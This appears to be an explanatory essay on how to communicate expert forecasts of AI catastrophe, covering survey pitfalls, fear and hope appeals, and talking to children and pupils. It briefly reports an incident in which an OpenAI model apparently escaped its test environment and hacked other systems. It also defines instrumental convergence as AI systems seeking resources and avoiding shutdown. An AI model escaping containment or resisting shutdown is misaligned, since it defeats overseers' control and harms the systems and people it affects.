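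The institute now runs a standing panel, on which experts and superforecasters have moved closer together. Panellists rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. Watching AI improve over those nine months may have brought the groups closer when argument could not. But the scale measures how big the effect will be, not whether it will be good, so someone who expects AI to end disease and someone who expects it to end humanity could both answer 10.

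The panel's results also show how easily a report can misstate what a forecast measures. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the institute for presenting some answers as the chance of rapid or slow progress, when the panellists had guessed what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid. A panellist who thought rapid progress unlikely would still answer 25 per cent if they were certain that a quarter of the panel would say it had happened. The institute corrected its wording.

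### Who counts as an expert

Anyone who wants a particular estimate of AI risk can get it by choosing whom to ask. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the survey to who chose to attend. The research group Epoch AI describes a set of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Three-quarters of the set saw more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

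There is also no neutral definition of an AI expert. Someone who has published a paper on image recognition may never have studied how an AI could escape control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21 per cent of the AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried, perhaps because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a more solid finding to report than any average probability.

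Surveying only people who study AI's harms brings in more relevant knowledge, but also more people who took up the subject because it worried them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 such experts in three rounds, and 214 completed all three. In its summary, MIT Sloan says catastrophic risks from AI are "far above standard tolerability thresholds". A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic in this study. Most readers would probably take the word to mean mass death, so a reporter who leaves out that threshold misleads them, even though the statement is true.

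### False balance and the two ends of the list

Journalists who distrust averages often interview one person from each side. This can misrepresent expert opinion, as it did in climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was natural, long after most climate scientists had accepted the first.

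AI has no such consensus, so inviting a sceptic onto a programme isn't a sign of false balance. But a programme that invited only the expert who said 90 per cent and one of those who said 1 would leave out the seven in between, and viewers would think that experts either expect doom or dismiss it. Printing the whole count only partly fixes this. When Koehler (2016) told people how many experts were on each side of a question, adding a comment from one expert on each side still made them see less agreement than the numbers showed.

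Many extreme AI forecasts circulated in September 2026. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Journalists can write a lively article by contrasting either figure with Yann LeCun's complete lack of worry. They can quote these figures honestly if they include Williams's condition and report where most researchers stand.

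But dropping the highest figures because they are unusual would be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. She compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence for the sake of a verdict everyone can accept, and so reaches the truth slowly. Still, many people with unusual views have been wrong. A reporter can't tell whether Irving is right, and can only say that his estimate is at one end of the range and explain his reasons for it.

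### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many speakers leave out the range because they expect doubt to make them less believable. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, they showed 5,780 people figures such as unemployment, either alone or with some indication of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range lowered their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A vague verbal warning that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

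The uncertainty in those figures was small, whereas estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) told people how good the evidence was for claims about public health. Readers who learned that the evidence was weak, or of uncertain quality, trusted the claim less and relied on it less in their decisions. In a 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice found that giving numerical ranges usually did no harm, but that telling people experts disagreed tended to reduce belief and trust.

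A candid speaker on AI should expect to lose some trust. That isn't always bad, because people ought to rely less on a precise figure when the evidence for it is weak.

Official definitions only partly reduce the vagueness that Sherman Kent found in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" for one below 10. In a study published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Even when they had the official definitions, many volunteers read both phrases as much closer to 50 per cent than the definitions allow. A later study across 24 countries found the same pattern. In both studies, printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning. So a researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning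 3 per cent, may frighten people more than the figure would.

The wording of a question can also change the numbers people give. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked others for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated the result, and that people who mean one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Until somebody repeats it, reports should print the question along with the answer.

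### Can full transparency mislead?

In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014), the political scientist Robert Keohane, the philosopher Melissa Lane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer set out five principles for such cases: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, while speakers may trade others off against one another.

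In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not yet model it. The IPCC disclosed this, but someone planning a sea wall could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The projection was precise about what scientists could calculate but left out what its audience needed. An AI survey report has the same fault if it gives the median to one decimal place and never mentions the people who answered 50 per cent or more.

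The philosopher Stephen John disagrees about openness, arguing in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no general duty to be transparent, open, sincere or even honest. Most people have a false picture of how science works, he says, so an accurate view of it can make them distrust scientists who deserve their trust. In 2009 hackers released emails in which climate researchers discussed a "trick" for presenting data and grumbled about critics. Inquiries cleared the researchers of fraud, but readers who imagined that good scientists never talk like that had reason, given that belief, to stop believing them. John thinks listeners need scientists to assert only what meets high standards of evidence, whatever the scientists privately believe.

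His argument works best where scientists have established a finding that gossip might undermine. They have no such finding on AI catastrophe, and their disagreement is most of what the public needs to know. Hiding it would also fail Sissela Bok's test, since few readers would agree beforehand to let experts conceal how divided they are.

John is right, however, that a reader who sees answers running from 1 to 90 per cent may decide that the experts know nothing and that there is nothing to fear. A reporter can prevent this without hiding any answers by adding, "They disagree about how large the danger is, but none of the ten put it below one in a hundred." In a real survey some people answer zero, and the reporter would have to say how many.

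## What frightening and hopeful messages do to people

The four views on how to talk about AI catastrophe rest on different assumptions about how listeners react. Nate Soares expects plain warnings to move people to act, while Yann LeCun and the campaigners who lead with hope expect frightened listeners to give up. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly by questioning people soon after they read or hear a message.

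### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 British and American adults, recruited in 2024 through Prolific, an online panel. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

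The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. The only result that fits the critics' fear came from the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

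Reading about extinction once does not seem to push other worries out of people's minds. But a government department with a fixed budget may have to choose between addressing extinction and addressing those other worries, even if its voters don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments do not settle how such stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

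### Fear, hope and support for a pause

The closest test of fearful against hopeful AI warnings is Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article saying that AI might cause a catastrophe. One article focused on the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

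The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Nine per cent of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. But readers found this article less credible than the other two. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it.

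The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. Readers who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. Campaigners who think only a halt can prevent disaster may therefore weaken support for one if they lead with hope to win people over. This risk is smaller for campaigners who want a regulator.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than an article's tone may explain its effect.

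Soares's own method has had a weaker test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote, compares 89 people's answers before and after a Harvard event where he spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with the host. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. These newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. This may not be an improvement, since experts remain deeply divided on the question. The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend.

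Telling people that the danger is close may not alarm them more. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told different groups of American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the dates much changed people's support for government action. The experiment was about jobs rather than extinction, and after two more years of AI progress people may find short timelines easier to believe.

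### Which warnings people find persuasive

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which in each set was most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked last overall. The method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show whether an extinction message moves people more than no message at all. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so their concern didn't clearly lead to political action.

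A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs would also fail Soares's test, which requires speakers to name the main danger as they see it. The next results suggest a way to name that danger and still be believed.

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals rated a script about AI as they heard it. The first version argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second version described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe seemed less far-fetched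 to them afterward. A rival script promising miraculous gains in health and food production did badly because participants did not believe it.

Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, and the two versions differed in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. It fits Philip Ball's complaint that journalists repeat forecasts without asking what they are based on. Listeners can check an account of an incident, but they have to take a chief executive's fears on trust. Participants in the first round also supported proposals such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true more widely, campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for such rules.

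### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

Most research on frightening messages comes from public health. The best-known theory, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, has two steps. People first judge how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they give the message no more thought. If it frightens them, they judge whether the recommended remedy works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both deal with the danger. Those who feel threatened but helpless may instead deal with their fear by denying or avoiding the message, as *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) explains.

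*Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defences that psychologists described as early as 1953: people stop thinking about the subject, turn on whoever warned them, or forget and play down what they heard. Someone who attacks a grim AI forecast may be reacting in one of these ways, but may also have found a flaw in it, so the theory doesn't justify treating every critic as frightened.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which is a modest effect. The average person who received it ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61 per cent of those who received a milder message or none.

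Some of their other findings bear on AI:

- Fear appeals worked better with an efficacy message, which tells people what they can do and that it would help. Without one they were weaker, but on average they did not backfire.
- Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise.
- Fear appeals did more to promote things people need do only once, such as getting a vaccination, than things they must keep doing.

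They also found no support for three predictions they drew from terror management theory about messages that mention death. Trippenbach and colleagues use that theory to argue that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* triggers defences that lead most people to dismiss it. They may be right about the title, but the health research offers little support for that explanation.

### The dispute over fear appeals

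*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which the psychologist Gerjo Kok and colleagues concluded in 2018 that they are effective only in very rare cases. Part of the disagreement is about which outcomes to count, because most studies measure what people think or intend and far fewer measure what they do. An earlier analysis by Kok's group looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero with the eight comparisons available. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

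*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated two kinds of efficacy message that earlier analyses had combined. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals worked better when they included information that the remedy was effective, but telling people they could carry it out made no detectable difference.

This is a problem for anyone warning the public about AI. People know that writing to a senator is easy, but they doubt it will do any good, and an honest campaigner can't promise that it will. A campaigner who believes a treaty would greatly reduce the risk can truthfully say so, and can add that treaties need public support. That is a weaker efficacy message than a nurse can offer with a vaccine, which protects whoever takes it.

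### Gloom in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because no individual can stop it either. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for a real tree.

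The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message, and the increase held even among sceptics. But among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, it reduced support for climate policies. It also reduced tree planting. Judging the message only by how widely people shared it would therefore have overstated its success.

Gloomy messages reduced tree planting, which LeCun could cite as evidence that gloom makes people give up. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have felt a few trees were futile against so large a problem. An appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, as did writing a letter to a child of the future about what one was doing for the climate, although the letter increased policy support more than anything else they tested. The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest,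 so people may have run out of patience. Some of the reduction remained after the researchers allowed for the time each exercise took, but they could not say how much of it came from helplessness.

Academics and members of the public tried to forecast the American results, but neither group accurately predicted how the messages would affect tree planting. Confident claims that fear paralyses people, or that it moves them to act, therefore deserve suspicion.

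### Threats that one person cannot remove

People can want the government to fix a problem without believing they can fix it themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people about their lives and then had an AI system help them write a story in which a distant problem affected them personally. In one experiment the problem was a cyberattack on satellites, and in the other it was a long wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to science funding. Few participants could do anything about either problem on their own.

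The personal story made both problems feel closer than an expert's story on the same subject did, by 0.38 and 0.36 standard deviations. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. The difference in support for science funding between the personal-story group and people who had written about something unrelated could have been due to chance. Making a threat feel close does not guarantee support for doing something about it, but the satellite result shows that a vivid warning can win support for a policy even when listeners can't fix the problem themselves.

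Neither experiment mentioned extinction. Anyone who used this method to tell parents how AI might kill their own children would have to measure how the message made the parents feel, as well as which policies they supported.

Some of this probably carries over to AI. A frightening message can change how dangerous people think something is, and it may win support for a law. It is less likely to produce sustained effort, especially if people can't see how it would help. Speakers should therefore ask listeners for something that fits the size of the problem. Telling people to use chatbots less would be a poor choice. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that people did not change their behaviour even when given feedback on their own carbon footprints, an approach that large environmental organisations promote.

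### Belief without marches

If more than half of Americans think AI may destroy humanity, it might seem odd that so few people protest. SmarterArticles argues this forcefully, writing that after the September 2026 warnings "nothing happened". Its main evidence is a march of about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organised the march with another group, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

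The turnout was tiny for a city of nine million, but the march took place on 28 February, more than six months before Jacob Coxon resigned. The essay gives no count of protesters after his resignation, so it can't show that the warnings failed to bring people out. It also compares a London march with American opinion polls.

The essay's evidence on public priorities has similar problems. In March 2026, a Gallup poll asked Americans how much they worried about 16 issues. Healthcare came first, with 61 per cent worrying a great deal, and AI was not one of the 16. The essay treats the omission as a sign of how little AI troubles people, but respondents could not choose an issue that Gallup had left out. Trippenbach and colleagues offer better evidence from a June 2025 survey, in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The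 6 per cent of American voters who named AI as a top issue also answered before September.

There was probably a real gap between belief and action before the September posts, but its size since then is unknown. People may still mean what they tell pollsters despite the gap. Someone may sincerely fear AI and stay home because one more marcher won't change anything. They can also keep using a chatbot without contradiction, since giving it up wouldn't make anyone safer. Witte's theory would predict much of this, because these people see a threat but no remedy that works. Other explanations fit equally well, including shallow belief and the demands of work and children.

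Warnings can also have an effect without marches. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's September call to slow development, and whether they follow through will matter more than how many people march through London.

### Lasting distress

None of these studies of AI warnings tracked whether people stayed anxious. Johanna asked readers what they had felt while reading, and Menon and Zhang asked about worry over jobs, but neither study can show how anyone felt a month later. The Harvard survey had no questions about distress. None of the studies measured hopelessness over time either, although the case for hopeful messages depends heavily on it.

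The remaining evidence is testimony, some of it painful to read. Members of PauseAI's forum described months of grief, and readers write to Cal Newport about their misery. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes a computer science student saying that mixed messages about AI can create "confusion, anxiety, and skepticism". These accounts show that some people suffer, but not how many or whether the warnings caused it, since anxious people may seek out frightening news. Moneywise also cites a Gallup finding that 48 per cent of Gen Z workers think the risks of AI at work outweigh its benefits, but people can hold that opinion without being distressed.

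The experiments would probably have missed rare but serious reactions even if they had tested for them. If one reader in a thousand responds to a warning with lasting, disabling anxiety, the expected number of cases in a group of 300, about the size of each of Johanna's groups, is 0.3. Most groups of that size would therefore have none, while an audience of ten million would have about 10,000.

The cancer studies are somewhat reassuring because they found little sign that honest bad news usually does lasting damage. But those patients had a doctor to question and a plan for their care. Someone who reads a grim AI forecast alone may have no expert to ask and no plan to follow.

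A proper study would randomly assign a large group of people to read either a warning about AI or something else, and measure their anxiety before reading and again several weeks later. It should also compare a warning alone with one that suggests something useful to do.

There is even less evidence about people under 18. The AI experiments studied adults. The youngest group that Trippenbach and colleagues report on, aged 18 to 24, ranked extinction messages fourth out of six themes, which is weak evidence of how a 13-year-old would respond. Tannenbaum and colleagues included some studies of children and found no clear link between a sample's average age and how well fear appeals worked. One of those studies, by Sturges and Rogers in 1996, gave health warnings to three age groups, with or without an efficacy message. The table shows how far each warning moved people's intentions in the recommended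 direction, in standard deviations.

| Age group | Without an efficacy message | With an efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Teenagers | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Adults | −0.34 | 0.27 |

In every age group, the warning did more good when it came with an action people could take. Each figure comes from fewer than 40 people, so none is reliable alone. The figures also measure what children intended to do about their health, not how frightened they were afterwards.

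## Talking with children at home and at school

A child who hears that AI may kill everyone will probably ask a parent or teacher about it, and some of those adults are frightened themselves. Molly Kinder was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read AI insiders' warnings of human extinction on her phone and stopped in her tracks, according to the CNN report *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026). A Turkish summary of that report, *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), adds that Kinder had founded an organisation concerned with AI's effects on society, but reacted as a mother rather than as a policy expert. Liz Black, a writer who lives near Philadelphia, had not thought about superintelligent computers when her son was born three and a half years ago, but now the fear is always on her mind. A mother from North Carolina went to Washington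 to tell her representatives she was worried.

Some of this fear comes from following the news closely. In Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), an essayist describes standing with a tight throat in a London park full of children after six months of reading warnings about AI. The writer thought that staying informed might mean being afraid. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI* (TIME, 2026), Karnal and Kreiter worry that people absorbed in what might go wrong will stop noticing what is beginning to go right. Children should hear about the good things too, but a child who has asked whether she is going to die needs an answer to that first.

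Julia Wise works for a charity in the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), she wrote that she tells her own children "not a lot" about it. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, but the children don't really grasp anything worse than the Covid pandemic. One daughter became interested in extinction when she learned about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. Wise thinks her children worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they have heard more about those outside the family. When she asked the older ones, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

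This is one family's account, written more than two years before the warnings of September 2026, but it suggests that when parents don't talk about the subject at home, other people decide what their children worry about.

### What children understand at 5, 10 and 15

Children have to understand death before they can understand extinction. In a 1984 review, the psychologists Mark Speece and Sandor Brent found that most children learn between the ages of five and seven that death is permanent, that the body stops working and that everyone dies. A five-year-old who asks whether AI will kill us all may think people can come back from death, or may mainly want to know whether Mum is going away.

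Most ten-year-olds understand death but find it hard to judge a speaker's authority or the size of a risk. In *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Bernard and McNall (2026) write that a ten-year-old can't tell a disagreement within the AI industry from the end of the world. They say specialists in schools are seeing the effects of the September warnings, but give no figures. McNall founded a company that sells character education to schools, so she has an interest in schools seeing a problem.

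A fifteen-year-old can follow the argument behind a grim AI forecast. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues found in 2009 that general reasoning reaches adult levels at about 16, while self-control and resistance to pressure take longer to mature. A teenager may therefore weigh a forecast sensibly when talking with family and still spend half the night scrolling through frightening videos.

Teenagers have related grim forecasts to their own lives before. Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack questioned more than a thousand American pupils about nuclear weapons, and many said the threat affected how they thought about their future. The sample was not random, so it can't show how common this reaction was.

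These ages are approximate. CentraCare (2025) notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics has separate advice for autistic children and children with developmental delays.

### Advice written for other kinds of bad news

Paediatricians and psychologists have published plenty of advice on frightening news, but they wrote it for shootings, disasters and similar events. No professional body in either field appears to have published advice on human extinction from AI.

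The AAP advises adults to start by asking what the child has already heard, whatever the child's age, and then to filter the information and present it in a way the child can understand and cope with (Schonfeld, *How to Talk With Kids About Tragedies & Other Traumatic News Events*). HealthDay's *Talking to kids about world events* relays further AAP advice to give the basic facts without graphic detail, tell children it's okay to be upset, and reassure them that officials are doing their jobs. Pediatrust's *Responding to Children's Emotional Needs During Times of Crisis*, adapted from an AAP brochure, suggests that parents share their own feelings only if they can also express a positive or hopeful plan.

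The advice about listening applies just as well to AI, but the reassurance doesn't. After a shooting in another city, a parent can usually say truthfully that the danger is over and was far away. An AI catastrophe may or may not happen, and if it did, it would reach the child's own home. Pediatrust also tells parents to focus on helping the people affected instead of on what could have prevented the event. With AI, parents have to focus on prevention, because there are no survivors to help. Kinder, who wants mothers to organise under a name such as "Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk", could honestly tell her children that this is her plan.

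Guides that do discuss AI are mostly about chatbots. Michigan Public (2025) reported experts' advice that parents should take the lead in teaching children to use them. A psychologist writing for ParentMap admits that Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings are slightly terrifying, but then discusses what teenagers do with chatbots in their bedrooms. *AI understanding for kids*, from the American children's hospital Children's Mercy, suggests telling younger children that AI is like "a very smart parrot" that repeats words without understanding them. That may stop a six-year-old from treating a chatbot as a friend. It won't help a ten-year-old who has heard that an AI escaped from a test and hacked another company, because the comparison doesn't explain how an AI could do that.

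Adults should also watch how a child copes after the conversation, looking for changes from that child's normal behaviour. Children's Mercy's *Talking to kids about tragedies* (2019) lists signs such as stomach aches, nightmares, clinginess and, in teenagers, changes in drinking or drug use. If signs of stress persist, the American Psychological Association's *How to talk to children about difficult news* (2015) recommends considering professional help.

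### "You are safe"

Harborview Injury Prevention and Research Center's *How to Talk to your Child* recommends that after a tragedy, parents reassure preschoolers and children aged 5 to 12 that they are safe. A parent who expects AI to kill the family may feel that saying this would be a lie.

How to answer a child's question about AI depends on what the child is asking. A five-year-old at bedtime usually means "Is something going to get me?" If a parent puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, and the risk is the same every day, the chance of it happening tonight is about one in 35,000. If the parent's estimate is 50 per cent, the chance is about one in 5,300. Most such parents expect the danger to come later, when AI is more capable, which makes tonight's risk even lower. "You're safe tonight, and I'm here" is therefore true in the ordinary sense of "safe".

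A parent can't honestly tell a child that nothing bad will ever happen to them or, if the parent thinks governments are failing, that officials have AI under control. The parent can say that many people are working to make AI safer. True answers that dodge the question are a harder case. One father told his eight-year-old that humans would definitely not go extinct in the child's lifetime, because humans can't be extinct while the child is alive. This did not make the child feel any better. If the father had said only "definitely not", he would have misled the child with a statement that was true by definition.

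Sissela Bok asks whether the people being deceived would agree to it. A young child can't answer that, but a parent can ask whether the child would accept the deception at 15. Most teenagers would understand why their mother didn't tell them at five that she put the risk from AI at 30 per cent, but fewer would forgive her for saying that she had checked and there was no danger.

A child who catches a parent lying about danger has reason to doubt the parent's next reassurance, including one about a lump or a house fire. Most teenagers forgive the lie about Father Christmas, but children don't rely on him for help with frightening truths. Bernard and McNall similarly think that telling children "Don't worry about it" teaches them not to bring the worry to that adult next time. They cite no study for this, but it is plausible.

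### Who should bring it up

Harborview advises against raising a tragedy with preschoolers unless they mention it, but considers it appropriate to raise one with children aged 5 to 12. Harvard Health's *Talking to children about tragedies and scary headlines in the news* bases the decision on whether the child will hear about the tragedy anyway. In that case, the child should hear it from a parent, and otherwise saying nothing is an option.

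Harvard Health's rule suits AI better, because children are less likely to hear about an AI forecast from other children than about a shooting. Parents have no reason to raise extinction with a five-year-old, who can't do anything about it and may never have heard of it. They can ask a ten-year-old, "Have you heard anything about AI lately?", which gives the child a chance to talk without revealing the frightening part. If the child brings up cheating in maths, the parent can talk about that.

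A fifteen-year-old has probably seen some grim AI forecasts online and will soon be old enough to vote. A parent who thinks the danger is serious should bring it up, if only to find out what the teenager already believes. Parents who warn about AI in public have a reason to bring it up earlier, because children should not learn from a classmate that their parent said on television that everyone might die.

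Parents may also disagree. A mother might put the risk at 30 per cent while a father thinks it is nonsense. Neither should use the child to win the argument. With a young child, the parent who would rather not raise the subject should usually prevail, since the parents can tell the child later but can't take it back. They should still answer direct questions, though, and the reluctant parent's preference should carry less weight as the child grows up. When the child does ask, both parents can say, "Mum is more worried about this than Dad is. We've talked about it a lot and we still don't agree." This is accurate and gives a ten-year-old an early example of the kind of disagreement experts can have about AI.

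The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) supports both protecting children and informing them. Article 13 gives children the freedom to seek and receive information. Under Article 17, governments should encourage guidelines that protect children from harmful material, and Article 3 makes children's best interests a primary consideration in official decisions about them. The convention binds governments, not parents, and the United States has never ratified it. But Article 5 offers a sensible way to reconcile these aims, because it says parents' guidance should suit the child's "evolving capacities". The wish to protect a child is a good reason to stay silent about grim forecasts with a five-year-old, but it usually doesn't justify refusing to answer a fifteen-year-old's serious question.

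### In the classroom

Teachers have less freedom than parents to share their own views. Their pupils have to be in the room, and some will feel they should agree with the person who marks their work. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled against Deborah Mayer, an Indiana teacher who had told her class during a discussion of the Iraq war that she honked her car horn for peace. The court held that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to present their own views to a captive audience against the school's instructions.

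In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in lessons, and requires balance when political issues come up. Whether governments should halt AI development is a political issue, but whether AI could kill everyone is a question of fact, even though nobody can settle it yet. A teacher can explain why some researchers fear extinction without telling the class which law to support. It would be a mistake to set a letter to a legislator as homework unless pupils could argue either side.

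A dispute about climate change shows what balance might require. In 2007 Stewart Dimmock, a parent and school governor, asked the High Court to stop the government from sending Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to English secondary schools. The judge found the film broadly accurate but said that parts of it went beyond the scientific consensus. For example, it suggested that the sea could rise by about six metres in the near future, while scientists expected such a rise to take millennia. Schools could show the film because the government had revised its notes for teachers to point out such problems.

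A school that shows Daniel Roher's *The AI Doc* would do well to supply similar notes, though they would be harder to write because there is no consensus on AI to compare the film with. The notes could instead report the range of expert opinion.

A teacher who is asked in class whether AI will kill everyone has to answer in front of about 30 pupils. They may include a child with an anxiety disorder, another whose grandmother has just died and a third whose father works for an AI company. The teacher should give a short, true answer that suits the most easily frightened child, then offer to talk to the pupil who asked afterwards. At an assembly of 11- to 18-year-olds, no speaker can suit both the oldest and the youngest, so detailed forecasts belong in classes for older pupils.

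Parents should know about a planned lesson in advance and be able to see the materials. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that parents with religious objections were entitled to withdraw their children from lessons using certain storybooks while their case continued. The case was not about AI, but some families might object on religious grounds to a lesson on how humanity could end. Teachers can't ask parents for permission before answering an unexpected question, and parents aren't entitled to have a teacher lie. A teacher who knows a family wants to handle the subject can say, "That's a good one to ask at home."

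Teaching children about possible catastrophe has caused controversy before. In 1983 the National Education Association, America's largest teachers' union, helped produce a course on nuclear war for pupils aged about 12 to 15. President Ronald Reagan accused it of frightening and brainwashing schoolchildren. Current AI courses are less alarming. AI4K12, an American project that sets out what schoolchildren should know about AI, has five "big ideas", the last of which is AI's effects on society. Bernard and McNall recommend a technique called "Name It To Tame It", in which pupils put a feeling into words before anyone offers solutions. This may calm a pupil, but it won't help the class judge whether a forecast is sound.

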